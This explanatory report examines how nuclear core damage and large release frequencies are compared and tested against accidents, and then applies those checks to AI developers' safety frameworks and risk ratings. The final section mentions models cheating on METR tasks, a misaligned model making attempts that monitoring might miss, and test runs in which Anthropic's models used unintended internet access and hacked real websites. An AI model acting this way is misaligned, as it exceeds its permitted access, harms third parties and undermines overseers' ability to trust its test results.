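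The Nuclear Energy Agency ran a newer exercise on digital control systems between 2017 and 2021. Organisations from Europe and Asia each built a PSA of the same simplified plant, and they found it especially hard to model a software fault that disables several channels at once. These exercises exaggerate the effect of modelling differences on a total CDF, because errors in a plant's many accident sequences partly cancel. They are most relevant to plants such as Sequoyah, where one human action dominates the CDF.

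### Peer review and capability categories

American operators now have independent analysts check their PSAs against the ASME and ANS standard. The reviewers record each shortfall, and the operator corrects it or explains why it does not matter for the decision at hand. Under Regulatory Guide 1.200, NRC staff can rely on this review instead of examining the whole model themselves.

For many requirements, the 2009 version of the standard distinguishes three capability categories:

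| Category | Failure data | Human error |
|---|---|---|
| I | Mostly generic | Pessimistic values acceptable |
| II | Plant records combined with generic data for the most important failures | Detailed analysis of the most important actions |
| III | The same for all failures | Detailed analysis of all actions |

NRC generally expects Category II when an operator uses a PSA to support a licence change. Reviewers assign a category to each requirement separately, so a PSA can be in Category II for failure data and Category I for human error.

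Peer review makes it less likely that a CDF depends on a gross error, a missing support system or a careless cut-off, but reviewers can accept two Category II PSAs that use different models of pump seals and human error. They also look at one plant at a time, so they may not notice that a sister plant's analyst made the opposite assumption.

The categories can also bias comparisons. A Category I analysis may use more pessimistic values, which tends to raise the calculated CDF. If the owner later pays for a Category II analysis, the calculated CDF may fall without any change to the plant. Comparing a Category I figure with a Category II figure therefore tends to favour the owner who spent more on analysis.

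### How large a difference means something

NRC advises comparing whole ranges instead of single values. In the 1990 study, the 95th percentile of CDF from internal events was 10 to 100 times the 5th percentile at each plant. NRC concluded from these ranges, with fairly high confidence, that Grand Gulf had a lower CDF than Surry or Sequoyah, but the difference between Surry and Sequoyah was not very significant.

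A simple calculation gives the same kind of answer for any pair. Suppose both CDFs have lognormal ranges of equal width and the errors in them are independent. If the second median is *r* times the first, the probability that the first plant really has the lower CDF is:

P = Φ(ln r / (σ√2))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, available in any spreadsheet.

| Ratio of the two CDFs | 95th percentile is 10 times the 5th | 30 times | 100 times |
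|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 68% | 64% |
| 3 | 87% | 77% | 71% |
| 10 | 99% | 94% | 88% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 99% | 96% |

For the reactors with estimated CDFs of 2×10⁻⁵ and 6×10⁻⁵, the chance that the one with the lower estimate really has the lower CDF is between about 71 and 87 per cent. That may be enough to decide which plant to inspect first, but it is weak evidence that one is three times safer than the other.

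Analysts who use the same generic data and methods share many errors, which partly cancel in a comparison and so raise the probabilities in the table. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the two estimates, the 77 per cent in the middle column rises to 86. However, Siu and colleagues note that published ranges typically cover uncertain inputs but not doubts about the model itself. The real ranges are therefore wider, which lowers the probabilities.

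In the 1990 study, NRC attached a caution to CDFs below 10⁻⁵, because events that the analysts had not considered might matter more than the ones they had. Suppose two plants report CDFs of 1×10⁻⁶ and 4×10⁻⁶, and each analysis omits accidents with a total frequency of 5×10⁻⁶. The true CDFs are 6×10⁻⁶ and 9×10⁻⁶, so the ratio between the plants is 1.5 rather than 4.

The caution applies to all the new designs whose estimates Siu and colleagues collected. The threshold for caution may be lower today, because PSAs cover more hazards than they did in 1990. But the lowest estimate, about 4×10⁻⁸ per reactor-year, still implies that everything the analysts overlooked would together cause core damage less than about once in 25 million reactor-years, and no operating record can support that.

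### Ranking plants or judging changes

Some analysts would use a PSA only to judge changes at the plant it models. The 1994 working group thought the plant examinations were mainly useful for licensing decisions and inspections at individual plants. If regulators ranked plants by CDF, an owner could improve its rank by refining its model without improving the plant.

The arithmetic mostly supports this view. The invented plant described earlier loses grid power 0.05 times a year and has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start 2 times in 100. Its operator now wants to keep one generator out of service for two extra days a year.

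| Model | CDF from loss of power | Increase from the extra two days |
|---|---|---|
| No shared cause of failure | 2.0×10⁻⁵ | 5.4×10⁻⁶ |
| Shared cause, 1 in 1,000 | 7.0×10⁻⁵ | 5.1×10⁻⁶ |

The two models' CDF estimates differ by a factor of 3.5, but their estimates of the change in CDF agree to within about 5 per cent. With one generator out of service, the plant depends on the other, and both analysts agree on that generator's reliability.

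The two models give different increases in CDF if the change affects the assumption on which they differ. For example, if the operator wants the same crew to service both generators on the same day, the chance of a shared failure doubles. CDF then rises by 5×10⁻⁵ under the second model and does not rise under the first. An error in a common factor also affects the calculated increase. If the plant loses grid power twice as often as the analyst thinks, both the CDF and the increase should be twice as high.

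There are also good reasons to compare plants with each other. NRC's guideline of 10⁻⁴ is the same for every plant, which would make little sense if CDFs from different analysts had nothing in common. A buyer choosing a reactor that has not been built has no changes to that plant to evaluate, and so has to compare designs. When two reactors of the same design have CDFs that differ by a factor of ten, either one plant has a weakness worth fixing or one model has an error. CDF comparisons therefore seem useful for deciding what to investigate, but a poor basis for ranking plants.

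### Which comparisons to make

The grades below assume that the two figures already match in definition, scope and units.

| Comparison | Grade |
|---|---|
| CDF before and after a change, same plant and same model | Sound, unless the change affects a disputed assumption |
| The main contributors to CDF at two plants, to find out why they differ | Sound, if both owners publish them |
| Plants that one team analysed with one method, when their uncertainty ranges barely overlap | Sound for which is lower, approximate for how much |
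| Operating plants with separate peer-reviewed PSAs, both reporting means | Order of magnitude |
| Old and new PSAs of one plant, to measure how much safer it became | Order of magnitude, unless someone runs the old design in the new model |
| A new design at 10⁻⁷ against an operating plant at 5×10⁻⁵ | The new design is probably lower, but "500 times safer" is not supportable |
| Two new designs from different vendors, both far below 10⁻⁵ | Do not rank them |
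| One accident sequence at two plants, from different teams | Do not compare |
| A median against a mean | Do not compare until both are means or both are medians |
| All boiling-water reactors against all pressurised-water reactors, to judge one plant | Do not use |

A reader who can question the analysts can often raise a comparison by a grade by asking each to rerun the model with the same value for the assumption that matters most. In the pair at 2×10⁻⁵ and 6×10⁻⁵, suppose pump seal leaks contribute 4×10⁻⁵ to the higher figure. The analyst for that plant assumed that the seals fail 1 time in 5 when they lose cooling, while the other analyst assumed 1 in 20 for the same type of seal. If both models use 1 in 20, the seal contribution falls to 1×10⁻⁵ and the second plant's CDF to 3×10⁻⁵. The ratio between the plants drops from 3 to 1.5, which is too small to show that the plants differ when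 separate teams produced the PSAs.

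## Checking the numbers against accidents that have happened

Definitions also affect how CDF and LERF compare with the accident record. Researchers can find as few as three accidents or as many as twelve damaged reactors in the same history, depending on how they count core damage.

### Which accidents count as core damage

A large part of the core has melted in five commercial power reactors: Three Mile Island 2, Chernobyl 4, and Fukushima Daiichi 1, 2 and 3. Some analysts count five reactors, while others count three accidents because one earthquake and tsunami caused all the Fukushima meltdowns.

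Longer lists add reactors where only part of the fuel melted. Raju (2016) points out in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* that the IAEA publishes no comprehensive list of core damage accidents, so researchers compile their own. He started from a list of 25 by Cochran and McKinzie and kept eight commercial reactors. Cochran's 2011 estimate used eleven reactors that had at some point supplied power to a grid.

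| Reactor | Year | Type | Fuel damage | Meets the ASME and ANS definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island 2, United States | 1979 | Pressurised water | Much of the core melted | Yes |
| Chernobyl 4, Soviet Union | 1986 | Water-cooled, graphite core | A power surge destroyed the core | Yes in severity, though it did not begin with a loss of water |
| Fukushima Daiichi 1, 2 and 3, Japan | 2011 | Boiling water | Much of each core melted | Yes, all three |
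| Greifswald 5, East Germany | 1989 | Pressurised water | Partial meltdown, according to Raju | Uncertain |
| Sodium Reactor Experiment, United States | 1959 | Sodium-cooled | 13 of 43 fuel elements damaged | Doubtful, because the reactor was very small |
| Fermi 1, United States | 1966 | Sodium-cooled prototype | Two fuel assemblies partly melted | No |
| Chapelcross 2, United Kingdom | 1967 | Gas-cooled | Fuel in one channel melted | No |
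| Lucens, Switzerland | 1969 | Gas-cooled, experimental | Fuel in one channel melted | No |
| Saint-Laurent A-1, France | 1969 | Gas-cooled | 50 kg of fuel melted | No |
| Saint-Laurent A-2, France | 1980 | Gas-cooled | Fuel in one channel melted | No |

All twelve reactors count if core damage means that any fuel melted. Most of the reactors that this broader definition adds do not meet the ASME and ANS definition, because too little of the core was damaged. At Saint-Laurent, for example, 50 kg melted in a core of several hundred tonnes.

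In all six gas-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors, something blocked the coolant in part of the core. PSAs of water-cooled plants generally leave out such local blockages, so comparing their results with an accident count that includes them makes the PSAs look too optimistic. Greifswald is the hardest case to classify. Raju includes it, but Siu and colleagues left it out when they derived a rate from Cochran's 2012 list, which marks some events as questionable.

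### Which releases were large and early

Chernobyl and Fukushima each released more than 100 times the 100 TBq of caesium-137 that several countries use as the threshold for a large release. Japan's nuclear safety agency estimated in 2011 that most of Fukushima's caesium came from unit 2 but that units 1 and 3 each released several hundred TBq. That makes four large releases if each reactor is counted separately, or two if each accident is counted once. Raju also counts Three Mile Island as a large release, although its release was far below any threshold in use.

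Siu and colleagues list when each release began and when evacuation started:

| Hours after the accident began | Core damage | Release starts | Evacuation starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island 2 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Chernobyl 4 | About 0 | About 0 | 10.5 |
| Fukushima Daiichi 1 | 4 | 15 | 6 |
| Fukushima Daiichi 3 | 42 | 66 | 6 |
| Fukushima Daiichi 2 | 77 | 109 | 6 |

Siu and colleagues classify Chernobyl as the only large early release. The evacuation of Pripyat, the nearest town, began about 36 hours after the explosion, which strengthens the case for calling the release early. The American definition requires the potential for prompt harm. Nobody off site died of acute radiation, so they had to judge that this potential existed.

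Three Mile Island's release was early but not large. The releases from Fukushima units 2 and 3 were large but late, since evacuation had begun days before. Unit 1 is less clear, because the first evacuation order covered only people within two kilometres, and the government extended it to ten kilometres at about the time the release began. An analyst who requires the evacuation to be effective, not just under way, could count unit 1's release as early.

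A PSA with a 24-hour cut-off would also include unit 1 and exclude the other two, one of which released the most caesium.

### Observed rates

The IAEA (2025) put the world's operating experience at about 20,200 reactor-years by the end of 2024. The IAEA's *In Operation & Suspended Operation* lists 415 operating reactors in January 2026, and IAEA data for July show 417. At about 416 reactor-years a year, the total would be roughly 20,900 by early October 2026.

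The observed rate is the number of events *n* divided by the reactor-years *T*. Because *n* is small, the rate needs an interval. The usual method assumes that accidents occur independently at a constant average rate, which makes their number follow a Poisson distribution:

P(n events) = (λT)ⁿ × exp(−λT) / n!

Here λ is the true rate. The lower end of a 95 per cent interval is the λ at which *n* or more events would occur 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper end is the λ at which *n* or fewer would. For three events the limits on λT are 0.62 and 8.77, and dividing by 20,900 gives limits on λ of 3.0×10⁻⁵ and 4.2×10⁻⁴.

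| What is counted | Events | Rate per reactor-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents with large-scale melting | 3 | 1.4×10⁻⁴ | 3.0×10⁻⁵ to 4.2×10⁻⁴ |
| Reactors with large-scale melting | 5 | 2.4×10⁻⁴ | 7.8×10⁻⁵ to 5.6×10⁻⁴ |
| Raju's list | 8 | 3.8×10⁻⁴ | 1.7×10⁻⁴ to 7.5×10⁻⁴ |
| Cochran's 2011 list | 11 | 5.3×10⁻⁴ | 2.6×10⁻⁴ to 9.4×10⁻⁴ |
| Large releases, by accident | 2 | 9.6×10⁻⁵ | 1.2×10⁻⁵ to 3.5×10⁻⁴ |
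| Large releases, by reactor | 4 | 1.9×10⁻⁴ | 5.2×10⁻⁵ to 4.9×10⁻⁴ |
| Large early releases | 1 | 4.8×10⁻⁵ | 1.2×10⁻⁶ to 2.7×10⁻⁴ |

Raju argues that the three Fukushima reactors must count separately because all three contribute to the reactor-years. That is right for estimating the rate, and a PSA for one reactor likewise counts every accident that damages it. But the three meltdowns shared a cause, so intervals that treat them as independent are too narrow. Allowing for this makes the standard error of the rate based on all five melted reactors about 1.5 times as large.

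### Comparison with PSA results

The average American CDF of about 5×10⁻⁵ lies inside the interval for three accidents, towards the lower end. If the whole world fleet had always had a given average CDF, the chance of at least three independent accidents by now would be:

| Average CDF per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,900 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 2.1 | 35% |
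| 5×10⁻⁵ | 1.0 | 9% |
| 1×10⁻⁵ | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 1×10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | 1 in 670,000 |

A historical average of 10⁻⁵ is therefore hard to believe, but 5×10⁻⁵ is only somewhat low. The comparison is fair only if the PSA covers all hazards, since a tsunami caused one of the three accidents.

For large early releases, Siu and colleagues give an average American PSA estimate of about 4×10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. At that rate, the world would have had about an 8 per cent chance of at least one by now. American reactors have had none in about 3,840 reactor-years, which is too few to test a rate that low. Siu and colleagues' method gives a 95th percentile of 1×10⁻⁴ for the American LERF, while the Poisson formula gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 7.8×10⁻⁴. Most of that eightfold difference comes from assumptions built into their method before any data are used.

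### Statistical studies

Siu and colleagues collected five accident rates that other authors published after Fukushima. Cochran wrote two of the studies, Gallucci and Kaiser wrote one each, and Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence wrote one together.

| Study | Events counted | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | 11 reactors | 14,400 | 8×10⁻⁴ |
| Cochran, 2012 | 6 reactors, including Fermi 1 | 15,400 | 4×10⁻⁴ |
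| Gallucci, 2012 | 6 reactors, including Saint-Laurent A-2, and American near misses | 14,000 | 3×10⁻⁴ for coastal sites worldwide, 1×10⁻⁴ for inland American sites |
| Kaiser, 2012 | 3 accidents | – | 2×10⁻⁴ |
| Lelieveld and colleagues, 2012 | 4 reactors with the highest accident rating | 14,500 | 2×10⁻⁴ |
| Raju, 2016 | 8 reactors | 15,247 | 5×10⁻⁴ |

The reactor-years differ by only about 10 per cent, so most of the fourfold spread between the worldwide rates comes from differences in the event lists. Lelieveld and colleagues also reduced their rate because they considered the 3×10⁻⁴ from their count too high.

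Another study, *How safe is nuclear power?*, as summarised in the blog post *Nuclear security* (2016), found one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, or 2.7×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. It warned that more than one such accident could occur within a decade, but none has occurred since. GZERO Media (2026) reports that no accidents other than Chernobyl and Fukushima have exceeded level 4 on the seven-level international scale, although Three Mile Island was level 5. The world's reactors have accumulated about 6,300 reactor-years since Fukushima. The chance of no core melt in that time is about 18 per cent at the study's rate, compared with 73 per cent at a rate of 5×10⁻⁵. The absence of core melts therefore favours the lower rate, but only by a factor of four.

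The severity threshold affects the estimate as much as the list of accidents does. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) puts the chance of a level 7 accident somewhere in the world within five years at 14 per cent, and of an accident at level 4 or above at 67 per cent. Converted to annual rates, accidents at level 4 or above are about seven times as frequent as level 7 accidents. The study attributes much of the uncertainty to the vague definition of a nuclear accident.

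Researchers also disagree about whether the rate has fallen. Kaiser's estimates for 1979, 1986 and 2011 are similar, and *How safe is nuclear power?* found little or no learning from past accidents, depending on the database. Sovacool reports in *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* that the rate of incidents and accidents fell from the 1960s until Chernobyl.

The disagreement may partly come from the use of different lists of accidents. Raju's list has six if Fukushima counts as one, and five of them happened in the first quarter of the world's reactor-years. If the accident rate had never changed, at least five of the six would fall in that quarter about 0.5 per cent of the time. The list of large-scale meltdowns has three accidents, two of them in the first quarter, and at least two would fall there by chance 16 per cent of the time. Only the longer list is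 therefore good evidence of improvement, and that improvement partly reflects the retirement of early gas-cooled designs.

### Objections to the observed rates

Many PSA analysts reject these comparisons because dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable, an assumption that Siu and colleagues call clearly invalid. Suppose nine reactors in ten have a CDF of 3×10⁻⁵ and the tenth has a CDF of 1.2×10⁻³. The average is about 1.5×10⁻⁴, close to the observed rate, but most reactors have a CDF about a fifth as high.

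The objection is sound, but an owner can't use it to determine which group a reactor belongs to. Before March 2011, for example, Fukushima's owner could have made the same argument about Chernobyl.

Choosing a narrower group of reactors does not solve the problem. Cochran also calculated a rate of 2×10⁻³ per reactor-year for boiling-water reactors with the two oldest American containment types, based on the three Fukushima reactors in 1,900 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima as one accident gives 5×10⁻⁴, with an interval from 1.3×10⁻⁵ to 2.9×10⁻³, which is too wide to be useful. He also chose the group after the accident, and a group chosen because it had an accident will tend to look dangerous.

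Siu and colleagues add that old accidents overstate today's risk because owners changed their plants after each one. This is true of the particular weaknesses the owners fixed. But if the argument were applied to every accident, each would be removed from the record as soon as owners had responded to it, and no accident could ever be evidence against a PSA. A fairer approach is to keep the accidents and let the estimated rate fall over time.

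Raju did this. He began with a simpler test of the vendors' figures, in which every possible accident rate was equally likely beforehand. The probability that the true rate is below a claimed value λ₀ is then approximately:

P(λ < λ₀) ≈ (λ₀T)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

The approximation works when λ₀T is small. For the EPR's CDF of 7.08×10⁻⁷, eight damaged reactors in 15,247 reactor-years give a probability of about 5×10⁻²⁴. Counting Fukushima once gives 3×10⁻¹⁸. When Raju let the rate fall by up to a factor of 50 as experience grew, the probabilities rose to 3×10⁻¹⁶ and 1×10⁻¹¹, still close to zero. He concluded that PSA methods are seriously flawed.

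His calculation rules out an average of 7×10⁻⁷ for the reactors that ran up to 2012, but no EPR was operating then, and the vendors' claim applies only to their new designs. He allows for improvement by assuming a steady 50-fold fall in the rate, but this puts today's rate only about 12 times below the historical average, or roughly 4×10⁻⁵ for his eight reactors. An EPR would have to be another 60 times safer to match its PSA, and the model cannot represent a design that is much safer than the others running at the same time.

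He also dates Three Mile Island to 1977 and, in one table, Chernobyl to 1984, both two years too early. These errors slightly favour the industry, because earlier accidents make the improvement look faster.

The same approach is more informative for existing plants. With three accidents in 20,900 reactor-years, the full formula gives about a 2 per cent chance that the world average is below 5×10⁻⁵. This is lower than the 9 per cent in the earlier table because Raju's starting assumption gives more weight to high rates. Either figure is a reason to suspect that PSAs are somewhat optimistic or that American plants are safer than the world average, but we cannot tell which from the accidents alone.

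Raju also argues that the industry's efforts to limit its liability show that it doesn't believe its own figures. This evidence is weaker, because a company might refuse unlimited liability for an accident that could bankrupt it, even a very rare one.

### Testing a frequency of one in a million

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a CDF is below 10⁻⁶ takes about three million reactor-years without an accident. The present fleet would need about 7,200 years to accumulate that many. Operating records therefore cannot confirm a vendor's figure of 10⁻⁶ or lower for any design.

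If a design's true CDF were 7×10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, the chance of core damage in its first 100 reactor-years would be about 1 in 14,000. A single core damage accident in that time would therefore be strong evidence against a PSA that reported this figure, although 100 reactor-years without one would be almost no evidence for it.

Parts of a PSA are much easier to test, because pumps and generators fail often enough for analysts to count the failures. Siu and colleagues report that NRC compared the failure rates of selected components in operation with the values in PSAs and found them generally consistent. The operating and PSA estimates also agreed reasonably well for four of the five types of safety system compared, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. Some early PSAs used higher frequencies for the start of accidents than were later recorded.

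These tests are good evidence for the inputs to a CDF, but much weaker evidence that the analysts combined the inputs correctly or thought of every shared cause of failure. Raju gives the example of Fukushima, where the tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year and they failed independently, the chance of losing exactly 12 in the same year would be about 10⁻¹¹.

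## Applying the same checks to risk measures published by AI developers

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers also publish judgements about rare, severe events, and readers compare these much as they compare CDFs. Most of these judgements are categories, words or grades, not frequencies. The checks on definition, scope, units and model still apply, and they usually show that two developers are describing different things.

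### Categories, words and grades

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable AI models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of data and can write text or carry out tasks on a computer. Each company has a safety policy that defines capability levels. Each level describes something dangerous a model might be able to do, and the company plans stronger safeguards for models that reach it.

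OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A model with High capability could worsen existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose severe risks.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic calls them CB-1 (known weapons) and CB-2 (novel ones) in the safety documents it publishes with new models. The other two concern the automation of research and misaligned AI, meaning a model that acts on aims its developers and users would reject.

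Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it rates some risks in words. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in the August report.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs. Ten of the indicators concern information sharing and only six concern risk assessment, so a company could improve its grade by publishing more without changing a model. The ranking also depends on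 the area. xAI scores lower than Alibaba Cloud overall but has a better grade for risk assessment, a D- against an F.

### Attempts to put a number on AI harm

A few researchers have tried to estimate harm from AI in the way a PSA estimates core damage. The most explicit attempt is by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply three terms:

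expected harm per year = attacks per year × probability of success × harm per successful attack

The harm that AI adds is the difference between an estimate of harm with AI and one without it. The estimate without AI is about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add an estimated $67.9 billion a year.

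Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that little data supports that figure. They chose the success rates and the effect of safeguards themselves, and adjusted the baseline for each type of attack until the baselines added up to $500 billion. Phishing, email fraud and common malware make up 73 per cent of the added harm. Defenders also use AI, and if that cancelled half of the added harm from these simpler attacks, the total added harm would fall to $43.1 billion.

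They put the most weight on a broader conclusion, that public access would add more than $1 billion a year even with the lowest baseline. But $1 billion is only 0.2 per cent of a $500 billion baseline, so almost anything that helped criminals slightly would add more than that. The conclusion is probably right, but exceeding $1 billion is a weak test of whether a model is unusually dangerous.

Some of their probabilities come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Its method is to estimate the risk in a set of attack scenarios without AI, estimate how much AI raises each probability, and combine the results in a Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain events depend on each other. Both people and AI models supplied estimates, but according to Anterola and colleagues, human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios.

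Anterola and colleagues gave no figure for biological weapons. They broke an attack into stages, each of which must succeed, but found too little evidence to estimate how often people would attempt one or how many people would be hurt.

In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent. They asked another group about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10 per cent. The second event is a subset of the first, so its probability cannot be higher. The NRC's guidelines for LERF and LRF are inconsistent in the same way because they use two definitions of "large", whereas the survey's inconsistency probably comes from the wording of the question.

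### Which test stands for the harm

Developers cannot measure "severe harm" directly before releasing a model, so they use tests as proxies. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues prefer the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Because there were so few attempts, the 95 per cent intervals are wide (26 to 88 per cent and 3 to 56 per cent) and overlap. The institute had earlier reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

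Anterola and colleagues propose that any model with a completion rate above zero should trigger stronger safeguards. To avoid acting on one lucky attempt, they require the lower end of the interval to be above zero. This requirement has no effect, because their method puts the lower end above zero whenever there is at least one success. Missed detections are a more serious weakness. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would fail all ten attempts about 60 per cent of the time, so it would probably not trigger the safeguards.

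Results also depend on the amount of computing used. Giving models ten times as many tokens, the units of text they process, let them complete up to 59 per cent more steps, with no sign of the gains levelling off. A result is therefore hard to interpret without its token budget, just as a time to core damage is hard to interpret without the decay heat.

Scoring rules can greatly change a single model's result. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, a horizon of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, slightly more than the factor of 21 for the invented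 plant with a filtered vent. METR had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher figures are doubtful under any scoring rule.

The second case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Models take the test through a harness, which is software that connects a model to the test and manages what information it keeps between steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the harness the foundation uses for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with one that includes memory features OpenAI designed. The 62.7 per cent is the right figure for comparing Astra with other models, but the 99.9 per cent is more relevant to a safety threshold, because somebody who wanted to misuse the model would use the best tools available.

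Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, studied when researchers can compare attack success rates, the share of attempts in which testers get a model to break its rules. They argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer depend on comparisons of unlike things or on poor measurements. For example, two companies might allow attackers different numbers of tries. If each try has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker succeeds 1 per cent of the time with one try and about 63 per cent of the time with 100. The companies could therefore report very different rates for equally robust models.

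Biological tests have a problem more like the one with water level and cladding temperature, which can cross their thresholds without the fuel overheating. Most measure knowledge, such as whether a model can answer questions about laboratory work. An attacker would also need materials, practical skill and a way to spread the biological agent, and Anterola and colleagues found no agreed tests for AI help with some of these later stages. A high score may therefore overstate the risk if the physical stages remain very hard.

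### How much harm crosses the line

The definitions for biological and chemical weapons are the easiest to compare, because both Anthropic and OpenAI have two levels.

| Level | Who gets the help | Compared with | Type of weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | No baseline given | Known, with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI High | Novices | Tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats |
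| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team that would otherwise need a rare specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | Novel, with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does all the work | No baseline given | Novel and highly dangerous |

Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High look similar, and Anterola and colleagues think a common standard would be easiest to reach there. CB-2 and Critical differ more. A model that helped an expert create a highly dangerous new agent could reach Critical. It would stay below CB-2 if the agent could not cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, or if the team still needed a specialist despite the model's help.

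Terms for severe harm cover a very wide range of outcomes. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for such things as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and gives no number. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. COVID-19 killed at least seven million people, about 140,000 times the SB 53 threshold for deaths.

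A company can also change its own threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold still applied to models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, create such weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded that many models already met this wording if taken literally, but said that the literal reading did not match the risk it cared about. By July it had replaced the wording with a test of whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new test a reasonable main scenario but worries that it ignores other routes to the same weapons. He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count. The change resembles the shift from core melt to core damage, except that Anthropic made it while models were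 close to the threshold.

For cyberattacks, the companies use different kinds of definition. OpenAI's High level covers a model that automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, whatever harm follows. Google DeepMind's 2025 level required enough help with attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic has no cyber threshold, though it could still restrict a model with strong cyber capabilities for other reasons. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026 and added safeguards under its policy. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network attack but crossed no cyber threshold, so a reader who ranked the two models by thresholds crossed would put them in the wrong order.

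Companies sometimes assign a level without showing that a model has reached it. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology without "definitive evidence". In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and in September OpenAI classified the model as Critical. These labels are closer to upper limits than to best estimates, so two models at the same level may differ considerably in the capabilities testers have observed.

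### Before or after safeguards

A capability level describes a model before safeguards, roughly as CDF counts damaged cores whether or not the containment holds. Anthropic's verbal ratings describe the risk that remains after safeguards, so they are more like a release frequency. Comparing "critical" for Astra with "low" for Anthropic's models therefore does not show which company's models are safer.

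*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about Anthropic's August Risk Report, describes how Anthropic concluded that the risk was "low". For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies the probability that it occurs, the harm it would cause and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. This calculation has nearly the same form as the sum for LERF, but most of its terms are expressed in words instead of numbers.

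| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in many situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low, taken together with harm | – | Low |

Multiplying probabilities given only in words doesn't produce a definite result, because readers can interpret the words differently. If one reader takes a "low" probability to mean 1 in 10 and another takes it to mean 1 in 1,000, the product of two such probabilities is 1 in 100 for the first and 1 in a million for the second.

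In June, Anthropic called the risk very low. In September, it changed its rating to "low" and explained that this reflected greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In a PSA, greater uncertainty can raise the mean CDF while the median stays the same. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic now considers a catastrophe more likely or is only less sure that it is unlikely.

Much of Anthropic's case for the last column depends on early detection. It argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try several times, that some attempts would happen where the company monitors its models, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. If staff had an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing each of 20 attempts, they would have an 88 per cent chance of noticing at least one. But a single gap in the monitoring could hide all 20, just as bad fuel oil can disable both diesel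 generators.

Mowshowitz reports that in 141,006 test runs, Anthropic's models had internet access that the company had not intended, and that in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records after incidents at OpenAI. This is strong evidence that Anthropic was unlikely to discover such incidents during those tests, though its monitoring of ordinary internal work may be better.

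### Internal use and missing safeguards

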